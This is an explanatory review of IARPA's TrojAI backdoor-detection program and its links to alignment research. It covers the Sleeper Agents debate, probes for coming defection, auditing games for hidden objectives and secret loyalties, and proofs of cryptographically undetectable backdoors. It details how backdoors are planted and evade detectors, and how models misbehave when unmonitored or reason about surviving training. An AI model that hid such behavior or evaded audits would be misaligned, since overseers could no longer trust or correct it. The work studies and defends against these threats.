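# The Influence of IARPA's TrojAI Program on AI Security and Alignment Research

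## What the TrojAI program tested and found

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It dealt with one way of sabotaging an AI model, in which someone with access to the training process plants a hidden behavior. The model passes ordinary tests, and the behavior appears only when the saboteur wants it to. The program built thousands of models, about half of them sabotaged, and paid research teams to identify the sabotaged ones.

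Researchers call the hidden behavior a backdoor or a trojan, interchangeably. The trigger is the feature, phrase or condition in the input that activates it. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with the example of a neural network, a model that learns from examples, trained to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained network still reads plain stop signs correctly, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign by putting a yellow sticker on the sign. If the network reads 97 out of 100 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, the backdoor has an attack success rate of 97 percent.

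A good trigger is rare, since a common one would go off by accident and expose the attack. It can still look natural. *TrojAI*, IARPA's official page for the program, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

IARPA announced the program to would-be contractors in February 2019 and published its call for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the program to more types of models and to a new task, mitigation, or removing or neutralizing a backdoor while keeping the model useful. The final report came out in January 2026.

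*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) traces the program's founding decision to focus on finished models to the way organizations get their AI. Many buy a model from a vendor, or download one and adapt it, and never see the training data. IARPA therefore asked mainly for tools that inspect a finished model, rather than tools that search training data for poison. This made the job harder, because defenders could not search the training data for signs of tampering, such as mislabeled stop signs. They had only the model's weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and perhaps a few clean examples. The testers also did not pursue backdoors built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can check the architecture against published designs.

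### How a challenge round worked

The program ran in rounds, each focused on one kind of model. The first round, in June 2020, covered image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models.

In each round, a test team from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners first built the models, producing 19,264 over the whole program. For the early image rounds, the team pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a colored polygon to some signs and changed the labels on those. It often added the polygon to other signs too but left their labels correct, so that the network had to learn to respond to the polygon only on particular signs. The team also tried to make its models accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training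 to trick a model that nobody has tampered with, because a detector might otherwise mistake a badly trained model for a trojaned one.

The testers then split the models into three sets. They published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets private. Research teams used the public set to develop detectors, programs that take in a model and return the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that it contains a trojan. Each team uploaded its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST's server ran the container on the hidden models, inside virtual machines with no network connection, and posted the results on a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter. Teams could submit again roughly every twelve hours. Because the research teams never saw the hidden models, they couldn't work out by hand which ones contained trojans.

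The leaderboard at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams spent much effort adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones, which did not make their detectors better at finding trojans. The program eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

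Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned model has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

Dividing all four scores by ten keeps their order the same, so the ROC-AUC is still 0.75. But the cross-entropy rises from 0.51 to 1.42, about twice the 0.69 that a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. ROC-AUC is the fairer measure of whether a method can tell the two groups apart. It is less useful to a buyer checking a single model, who also needs to know what score should cause alarm.

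### Looking for traces in the weights

Most of the detectors fell into two families. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model. Planting a trojan changes some of the weights, and the method depends on those changes leaving a pattern. A typical pipeline computes simple statistics for each layer (the largest and smallest weight, the average, the spread, measures of the layer's structure as a matrix), then trains an ordinary classifier on models known to be clean or trojaned. Once the classifier is trained, checking a new model is usually fast.

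This worked very well on small models. Reese and colleagues report ROC-AUCs of 0.99 for such a pipeline in two malware rounds and in the first round with game-playing agents, and 0.95 in a question-answering round. But it scored only 0.72 in a third malware round and 0.75 in a round of object detectors.

A linear classifier applied directly to the weights scored 0.96 on the object detectors from the August 2022 round, but no version of it scored above 0.56, close to chance, on those from February 2023. The earlier round used two model designs and a single dataset, while the later one mixed several designs and datasets. The method had therefore done well where the models resembled one another, but a buyer with an unfamiliar model has no set of similar models to compare it with.

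A related problem is that reordering a network's hidden units moves its weights without changing what the network computes, so a detector that relies on the weights' positions fails. Sorting the weights first helped a great deal with networks trained from random starting points. On one set of traffic-sign classifiers from outside the program, it raised ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But on TrojAI's own image classifiers, sorting made detection worse, in one case lowering ROC-AUC from a perfect 1.0 to 0.80. Those models generally started from a shared pre-trained network, so the positions of their weights carried information. The test team also noticed that detection is much easier when many models descend from one clean network, because a detector can subtract that network's weights and study the difference.

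Model size was the more serious obstacle. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, detection got worse as models grew. A large network has many parameters that its main task hardly needs, and a backdoor can be spread thinly across them. Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model as suspicious, it does not reveal the trigger, so the buyer has no trigger to test.

### Working backward to the trigger

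Trigger inversion works backward from a model to reconstruct an input that would activate a backdoor. With an image classifier, the detector starts with clean images of one class, such as stop signs, and searches for a small change that would push all of them into another class. It refines the change step by step using the model's gradients, which measure how the output shifts when each pixel shifts. In a clean model, the change it finds tends to be large or unreliable. If one small patch changes the classification of many images, the detector has probably found a planted trigger or something that works like one.

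Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's contests, and their results support this. The best entry reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.91 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which they list scores. They use the label loosely, since some of the entries, such as those for game-playing agents, look for side effects of a trojan and never reconstruct the trigger. In the February 2023 object detection round, where the linear classifier had performed close to chance, a trigger inversion method from Purdue University scored 0.93.

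Searching for a trigger takes a lot of computation because the scanner usually does not know which class the attacker targeted or which class the trigger works on, so it may have to try every combination. The search is even larger for object detectors because one picture contains many possible boxes. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for a single model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds by picking out the most likely pairs of classes and dropping unpromising boxes during the search.

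A search for trigger words in text has no gradient to follow, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. PICCOLO, a method from Purdue, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, since probabilities can change smoothly. It then raises the probabilities of words that cause the wrong answer and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 over 3,839 models.

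For language models, the same group looked for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence assigns very high probability to each next word once the sentence has begun. The detector therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as an opening and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. It scored a perfect 1.0 in the program's first language-model round, in April 2024.

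The perfect scores in this round are less impressive than they sound. The hidden test set held only 12 models, and the test team had planted its triggers and responses word for word, which it later considered a weakness. A trojaned model given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", because the testers had exposed it to the phrase so often while inserting the trojan. The team then made subtler trojans, in which the trigger caused a model to answer the question properly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude in their summary that the number of possible text inputs and the newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

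Trigger inversion also depends on the trigger being small and consistent. The testers included color filters because they cover the whole photograph rather than a small, fixed area. Some of the program's own researchers also designed a way of planting trojans that weakens the gradient signal, and it evaded gradient-based detection.

### False alarms and narrow detectors

Detectors often flagged clean models as trojaned, partly because of natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns from ordinary data with no attacker involved. For example, a network whose training images show cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers this weakness can exploit it much as they would a planted trigger.

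The testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged as trojaned. In most of the rounds they examined, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. Many had received stronger training against adversarial examples than the others, but this did not hold in every round, and the testers could not establish a cause. In a separate experiment, they optimized small patches to fool clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. They found patches that fooled clean models, but these worked less reliably than planted triggers, which the testers had engineered to succeed nearly every time. On some trojaned models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger.

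Natural trojans do not have to look like patches. The testers trained a model to identify the type of facility in satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities was sharply different for images taken between 8 and 9 a.m., although nobody had planted this difference. It is hard to say whether a detector that flags such a model has made a mistake, since the model does have an exploitable weakness.

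Some detectors also overfit to the round they were built for. NIST took detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on one another's models. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. Another team improved with practice, and its February 2021 detectors also worked on the August models and did tolerably on the December ones. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. In the February 2021 round, detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their entries to the hidden test data through repeated submissions.

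Trojan removal remained an unsolved problem. Methods from the mitigation rounds could lower the attack success rate, but Reese and colleagues state that none can guarantee complete removal.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

Nearly all of these results concern trojans that work reliably, because the testers discarded models in which the trigger was weak. But an attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor, which takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. A backdoor that works one time in three is good enough if the trigger will appear often or the model has many users. The testers therefore ran existing detectors on some of the discarded models.

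The testers began with the question-answering round of August 2023. They measured a trojan's success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answer to a triggered question matched the one the attacker wanted. Official models had to score above 0.75. Rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. When the testers reran every detector submitted to that round up to March 2024 on the rejected models, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so detection depended little on the trojan's strength.

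The results were different in the April 2024 language-model round. A trojaned model qualified officially only if every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers found 12 models in which every trigger missed that threshold, and reran four detectors on them that had each scored a perfect 1.0 on the official set. Scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to support strong conclusions about weak trojans in general. Still, the official trojans in that round had been easy to find because the models had nearly memorized them, and a model may well have memorized a trojan less thoroughly if it often fails to activate.

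### What the program left out

TrojAI never tested audio or speech models. Reese and colleagues list three other gaps: models above seven billion parameters (the program built models with up to nine billion), advanced reasoning models, and agents, which plan and act through other software.

The testers made one attempt to produce a hidden behavior without planting it. They set up simple game worlds whose rewards favored a "treacherous turn," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a learning system conceals an unwanted behavior from its human observers until they can no longer prevent it. Training alone never produced such a turn, but the team easily planted one by poisoning the training data.

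Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that this will let it pursue other goals later. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, later compared it to a backdoor, although deceptive alignment would come from the model's own goals rather than from an attacker.

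## Planted backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals

To test a method for detecting deceptive alignment, researchers need models already known to be deceptively aligned, and ordinary training does not produce models labeled that way. Alignment researchers have therefore used backdoored models as stand-ins, since anyone can plant a backdoor in a model and know exactly what is wrong with it.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one, and a model that is aligned everywhere to the original. The trigger corresponds to whatever clue the model uses to detect that it has left training. In both cases, the two models behave alike except on the trigger.

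The main difference, the absence of an attacker, matters a great deal to someone designing a training process to prevent the problem, but less to someone who must find out what is wrong with a finished model. Either way, the fault appears only on an input that testing is unlikely to include. A deceptive model might, for example, wait to misbehave until it sees the factors of a certain 2,048-bit number. Nobody can compute these factors today, so no test could include them. But the model would need some internal machinery to recognize the factors and act on them, and a tool that examines the model's internals might find that machinery without the trigger. The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, made a similar case on its website, where they called trojans the closest modern analogue to a treacherous turn.

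Planted backdoors differ from hidden goals in two ways that matter even to someone debugging a model. Most researchers plant trojans crudely, by adding doctored examples to the training data, and a detector may only be detecting signs of that method. Reese and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, which use an ordinary feature such as a red car as the trigger and leave the images untouched, and note that these are harder to detect. A deceptive model's trigger would presumably be at least as natural. Trojans also tend to cause misbehavior at once, as when a network sees the yellow sticker and misreads the sign. A model with goals of its own might instead gain influence through a long series of steps that each look harmless, with no single input that visibly changes its behavior. TrojAI's late trojans, which answered a question properly before drifting into an advertisement, only slightly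 resembled this.

### The dispute over Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, is the best-known work to rely on this comparison. It found that harmful behaviors planted in language models could survive standard safety training. According to the summary by Reese and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to bring out bad behavior, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, hiding the behavior instead of removing it.

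This finding is fairly straightforward as evidence about sabotage, but researchers disagree about what it implies for models that nobody has sabotaged. Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's lead researchers, defended its relevance to those models in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. He compared the paper's models to laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, but the mice give researchers something concrete to work on.

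Some of the models wrote out reasoning, before answering, about how to get through training so that they could act differently later. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the models' behavior changed too. Hubinger's main argument is that the reasoning therefore caused the models to behave well in training. He regards this causal link as the core of deceptive alignment, regardless of how the models came to reason this way. The team also tested an old hope that safety training would remove the scheming, since a model can behave well without it. The reasoning made the bad behavior easier to remove in the smallest models but harder to remove in the largest.

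The interviewer, Daniel Filan, was not fully persuaded. He argued that an actor improvising the part of a chef will do different things if someone changes the script, but still has an actor's motives. Hubinger mostly accepted this, and guessed that the models were fundamentally following an ingrained instruction to be deceptive. Filan also suggested that the network might implement planted deception differently from deception that arises by itself, so safety training might work much better on the second kind. Hubinger replied that it could equally work worse, and that nobody can predict which.

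Filan also complained that the reasoning seemed cartoonish. When a model was offered a deal in return for revealing its true goal, it would calculate the expected payoffs from made-up numbers, and it sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger thought this strengthened the result, because clumsy deception should be easier to remove and the training still failed to remove it.

Other alignment researchers objected that the experiment measured how well training removes reasoning that earlier training had directly planted. They argued that in the reverse case, where a planted habit of kindness survived training in cruelty, hardly anyone would take the result as proof that kindness in general cannot be trained away. Defenders of the paper answered that the deceptive reasoning persisted even during safety training, while the models were producing good answers, and that adversarial training increased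 it. Those results are good evidence that the planted reasoning was sturdy, but much weaker evidence about reasoning that a model might develop on its own.

Hubinger conceded more about interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because the exact structure of the behavior matters there and depends on how the researchers planted it. His team had already run into this problem with a method that worked almost too well.

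### Probes that detect a coming defection

The method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. In a 2024 follow-up post, Anthropic described how to build one from two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, but one gave the answer "no" and the other "yes". The researchers ran each text through the model and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a list of numbers that represents a direction from safe toward dangerous. With more than two texts, they subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other.

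To check a new prompt, they recorded its activations at the same layer and at the last token, before the model began its answer. They multiplied each activation by the matching number in the direction and added up the products. A high total predicts that the model is about to misbehave. For example, if activations were only two numbers long, and the "no" text gave (3, 1) and the "yes" text gave (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

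Neither text contained the trigger or any hint of the planted behavior, yet the probe achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.993 at distinguishing prompts that would set off the behavior from those that would not. Similar questions also gave scores above 0.99, and the method worked on models with different triggers and planted behaviors, such as writing insecure code and insulting the user. This is dynamic detection, which checks whether the present input is activating a backdoor. TrojAI's contractors had to judge a model in advance, which this method could not have done because it raises an alarm only once a trigger appears.

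The researchers were suspicious of such good results from what they called "borderline silly" training data, so they ran several checks. On a version of Claude 2 with no planted behavior, the probe did not separate the prompts, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer mostly did much worse, but those built from questions about unrelated facts, where one of the two answers was plainly false, scored as high as 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. That direction is no use as a detector, because nobody could have picked it out without already knowing which prompts were dangerous, but its score does show how large the signal was.

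The probe worked because, partway through the network, the biggest single difference among coding prompts was whether the model was going to sabotage its answer. Other prompts that contained the same cue, but that the model answered normally, did not show this split, so the probe was responding to more than the cue. Anthropic's researchers warned that the signal might be so strong because of the way they had planted the behavior. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no such signal.

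TrojAI's test team later ran a probe study that bears on this worry. Reese and colleagues took 40 of the models built for the April 2024 language-model round, including some that had failed the official entry requirements, and computed directions by the same subtraction of averages. Their task was easier in one respect, because they built each probe from examples that contained the actual trigger. To stop the probe from merely recognizing the trigger's last word, they ran a second version in which the clean texts also contained that word. The best scores changed little. When they used the best layer for each trojan, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993.

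The gap between the mean and the median came from two groups of trojans. In one, the test team had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and probes averaged 0.998. In the other, the response could come anywhere after the trigger, and the average fell to 0.865. No other training choice the team examined, such as the number of poisoned examples or the length of the trigger, had nearly as much effect. The attack success rate was related to the probe's score across all the trojans, but the relationship was much weaker within each group and slightly negative in the second.

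So a choice made while planting the trojan largely determined how well a probe could detect it. This makes it reasonable to worry that Anthropic's signal was an artifact, but doesn't prove it, since the models and triggers were different. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the probe reads the model at the end of the prompt, when a model that will misbehave partway through its answer may not yet show much sign of it. If so, a deceptive model that waits before misbehaving would look more like TrojAI's harder group than its easier one.

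The test team had less success with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to express a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize. The team trained them on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully", using 16,384 features at each of 12 layers. Some features corresponded to recognizable ideas, such as quantity or music.

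If one of the features represented the trojan, adding "playfully" to a passage should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. A harmless control word, "talkative", should have had no such effect. The sets differed more in the poisoned model at several layers, but they also differed between benign passages, so the team could not conclude that it had found a trojan feature. The team tested only two models and did not try to steer the autoencoders toward the trojan, so the failure is weak evidence that no such feature exists.

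### Contests and benchmarks

In the probe study, TrojAI took up a method that alignment researchers had already used. TrojAI's clearest influence on alignment research is on the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) name the TrojAI competition as a predecessor and credit it with exploring many domains and tasks. Their detection track had much the same format as a TrojAI round, with ROC-AUC as the score.

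The organizers trained their own networks, though, and asked instead how hard a trojan is to find when its maker tries to hide it. In one track, contestants built trojans to evade three existing detectors, and the winning entry reduced the best detector's score to 0.493, which is chance level. The organizers then used one of the leading evasion methods to make 500 new trojaned networks and challenged the detection teams to tell them from 500 clean ones. The best standard detector scored only 0.603, but two teams scored a perfect 1.0, so trojans that evaded the known detectors were not hard to find for teams that built new ones. All of these networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

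Some people also seem to have worked on both projects. TrojAI's final report lists Di Tang and Zihao Wang among the Indiana University researchers, and both are co-authors of the challenge paper. A team called "Di Tang" won the evasion track.

Contestants in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* received a language model containing thousands of trojans and had to find the triggers. They did not have to decide whether the model was trojaned, which had been the central question in TrojAI.

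*Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) introduced a benchmark that came closer to deceptive alignment itself. It arranged 36 language models into 324 pairs. One model in each pair always behaved well, while the other misbehaved when it was unlikely to be caught, such as when a company's monitoring had broken down. The misbehaving model had to infer that it had an opportunity, rather than respond to a fixed trigger phrase. Detectors had to identify this model using only prompts on which both models gave the same answer, so they had to examine the models' internals.

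The best method, which the researchers found partly by accident, picked correctly in 98 percent of pairs. They had looked for a direction in the activations that would make a model "believe" it could safely misbehave. Adding this direction exposed the bad models perfectly, but subtracting it or adding random noise worked just as well. Apparently any disturbance was enough to make the bad models reveal themselves. Two other methods, which tried to measure how late a model reached its decision and how much it attended to oversight, did no better than guessing.

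Clymer and colleagues trace their idea to *Sleeper Agents* and to BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers. TrojAI's report also treats BadNets as foundational, so the two projects may be similar more because both draw on BadNets than because one directly influenced the other. The designers of these alignment benchmarks made their own models, which does not fit Reese and colleagues' claim that TrojAI's datasets "have become a standard in AI safety research".

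To study how poisoned language models distribute their attention, TrojAI's test team used a model that ETH Zurich had hosted for a 2024 competition, and found that the model's answers drew heavily on the trigger. The team also entered a 2024 interpretability contest with a tool that reconstructs an image trigger, describes it in words and has an image generator redraw it more clearly. To judge the entries, 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The tool came second overall, although its results varied widely, with 92 percent of participants identifying a clownfish and 5 percent identifying the texture of elephant skin.

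### Audits for hidden objectives

Since 2025, much of this work has used auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden objective in a model and another team tries to identify it. In an early game at Anthropic, three of four teams found the objective. The UK's AI Security Institute borrowed the design to study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. It set two of its own teams against each other and compared ten detection methods.

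Human teams are scarce, and each can play a given auditing game only once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent to investigate 56 purpose-built models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These included flattery, skepticism about AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models had 70 billion parameters, far more than any in TrojAI. The agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

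With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals helped only on the easier models. Sparse autoencoders generally helped little, but on one set of models the agent uncovered the skepticism about regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without them.

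The training method also strongly affected these results. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, but only 22.2 percent of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had received the stronger training. A tool tested only on the easier models would look far better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges naturally. Anthropic raised the same concern about its probes. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* as earlier work but do not cite TrojAI.

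A smaller experiment tested an audit that Anthropic runs on real models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of transcripts. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide.

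Secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, are a harder case. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) distinguishes loyalties that need a password from loyalties that operate all the time. Those that need a password are trojans in TrojAI's sense, but those that operate all the time have no trigger, so trigger inversion cannot detect them. The note suggested that audits using conversation alone could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models.

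Four months later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reported much less promising results. Its models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, encouraged extreme actions in favor of one politician, but only in conversations with users who already held extreme views. The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both whom the model was loyal to and the circumstances in which the loyalty would appear.

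Five techniques based on prepared prompts detected nothing at the first three levels, even though auditors at the third already knew the circumstances. Once auditors knew the principal, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17 percent of 30 attempts. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones at the first three levels. At the highest level, it drew out the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of runs on the three main models, but the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of runs, so even a correct suspicion was hard to confirm.

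These audits did not use the models' weights or activations, so they do not show how well TrojAI's detectors or Anthropic's probes would have done. Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another AI model to rate samples of the training conversations for signs of a problem. It identified poisoned examples even when harmless ones greatly outnumbered them, though with less precision as the poisoned share fell. A developer could run this check, but it requires training data that the buyer in TrojAI's scenario, who receives only the finished model, does not have.

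## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no detector will find in any practical amount of time. The proof relies on certain standard assumptions of cryptography. The result holds even if a buyer can read every weight in the finished model and try as many inputs as time allows.

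"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it already knows about. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

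### Two kinds of undetectability

The definition compares the honest training procedure that the customer asked for with one that returns a backdoored model and a secret key for activating the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. On TrojAI's ROC-AUC metric, every efficient detector would score practically 0.5 once the models were large enough.

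The strength of this guarantee depends on what the detector can access. Black-box undetectability means that a detector cannot detect the backdoor by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. White-box undetectability means that it cannot do so even with a complete description of the model, including all the weights. TrojAI's detectors had the weights, so only a white-box proof would rule out every detection method available to them.

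### A backdoor that needs a signature

In a simplified version of the black-box construction, the attacker divides the numbers that make up an input into 100 groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. A small circuit added to the model counts the non-negative numbers in each group and takes over the output if all 100 counts match the secret pattern. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern has a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching, so ordinary testing almost certainly won't trigger the backdoor. But the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group.

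Anyone who reads this circuit learns the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The model contains only the public key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original.

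This method works on any model. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Even someone who reads all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger inversion, which has to find such an input, fails. Seeing many inputs altered to trigger the backdoor does not help an outsider make a new one.

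However, the construction is not white-box undetectable, because someone who inspects the network closely may notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check the signatures, which might make this part look more natural inside a large model, but they could not prove that it would go unnoticed. A buyer might also spot it by comparing the network's architecture with published designs.

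### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a training method called Random Fourier Features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input numbers by random weights, adds up the products, adds a random shift and takes the cosine of the result. Training adjusts only the output layer, which combines the hidden units' outputs into a yes or a no.

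Write g for a unit's random weights, b for its shift and g·x for the sum of the products with an input x. The unit's value is then cos(2π(g·x + b)). The attacker chooses a secret key s, which is a list of numbers as long as the input, and draws the weights so that g·s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. This shifts the angle inside the cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign:

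cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

The key changes the sign of every hidden unit, so the output changes sign too. Suppose two hidden units have the values −0.8 and 0.3 for a loan application, and their output weights are 1 and 2. The total is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, which is negative, so the model rejects the loan. After the attacker adds the key, the values become 0.8 and −0.3, the total becomes 0.2, and the model approves the loan.

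The tampered weights look like ordinary random numbers in every direction except the key's, along which they bunch into evenly spaced layers. Finding that direction is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe that these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption systems on them. An efficient detector for this backdoor would prove the cryptographers wrong, whether it used weight statistics, trigger inversion or any other method.

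The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could demand proof that the company had run the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or have the company prove that it had drawn them fairly. One weakness of the construction is that the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too.

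A similar construction works for another type of one-hidden-layer network, under a different assumption about how hard it is to find hidden patterns in random data. In both cases the hidden layer's weights stay random, whereas today's language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training later changed the tampered weights. Their statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore much broader than what they proved about detectors that can read the weights.

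### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make an undetectable backdoor survive a buyer's attempt to remove it by training the model a little further. The attacker combines three copies of the network and adds a final unit that outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the other two still determine the output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the output would respond to a small change in each weight separately. Because no such change affects the output, the method leaves every weight unchanged.

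Unlike the experiments in *Sleeper Agents*, this is a proof, but it concerns an artificial network. A buyer would probably become suspicious of a model that further training could not change at all. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor also persist without the three copies, because the signature checker is inactive on ordinary inputs and training has nothing to correct. Whether the white-box backdoors can be made equally durable is an open question.

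A more promising defense is to average over noise. The buyer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. A slightly altered input has nearly the same noisy copies as the original, so it must get nearly the same answer. This holds for any model, even one built maliciously.

The further the backdoor moves the input, the more noise the defense needs and the more accuracy it can lose. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the theorem limits the change in the averaged output to about 3.84 times the size of the alteration divided by the size of the noise. If the alteration has size 1 and the noise has size 40, the output can change by at most 0.1. With noise of size 2, the limit is 1.92, which is almost the whole range and so gives almost no protection. But noise also blurs the differences between unaltered inputs, and increasing it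 from 2 to 40 makes the worst-case loss of accuracy twenty times as large. The buyer also has to guess the size of the alteration. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger alteration or build a signature backdoor that tolerates some noise.

### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

Goldwasser and colleagues do not cite TrojAI, which had been running for two years. The empirical work in their introduction is academic. It includes BadNets and a 2021 paper on "handcrafted" backdoors by Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, which they consider the closest to their own work. They mention NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, only when discussing a backdoor in one of its cryptographic standards, a random number generator.

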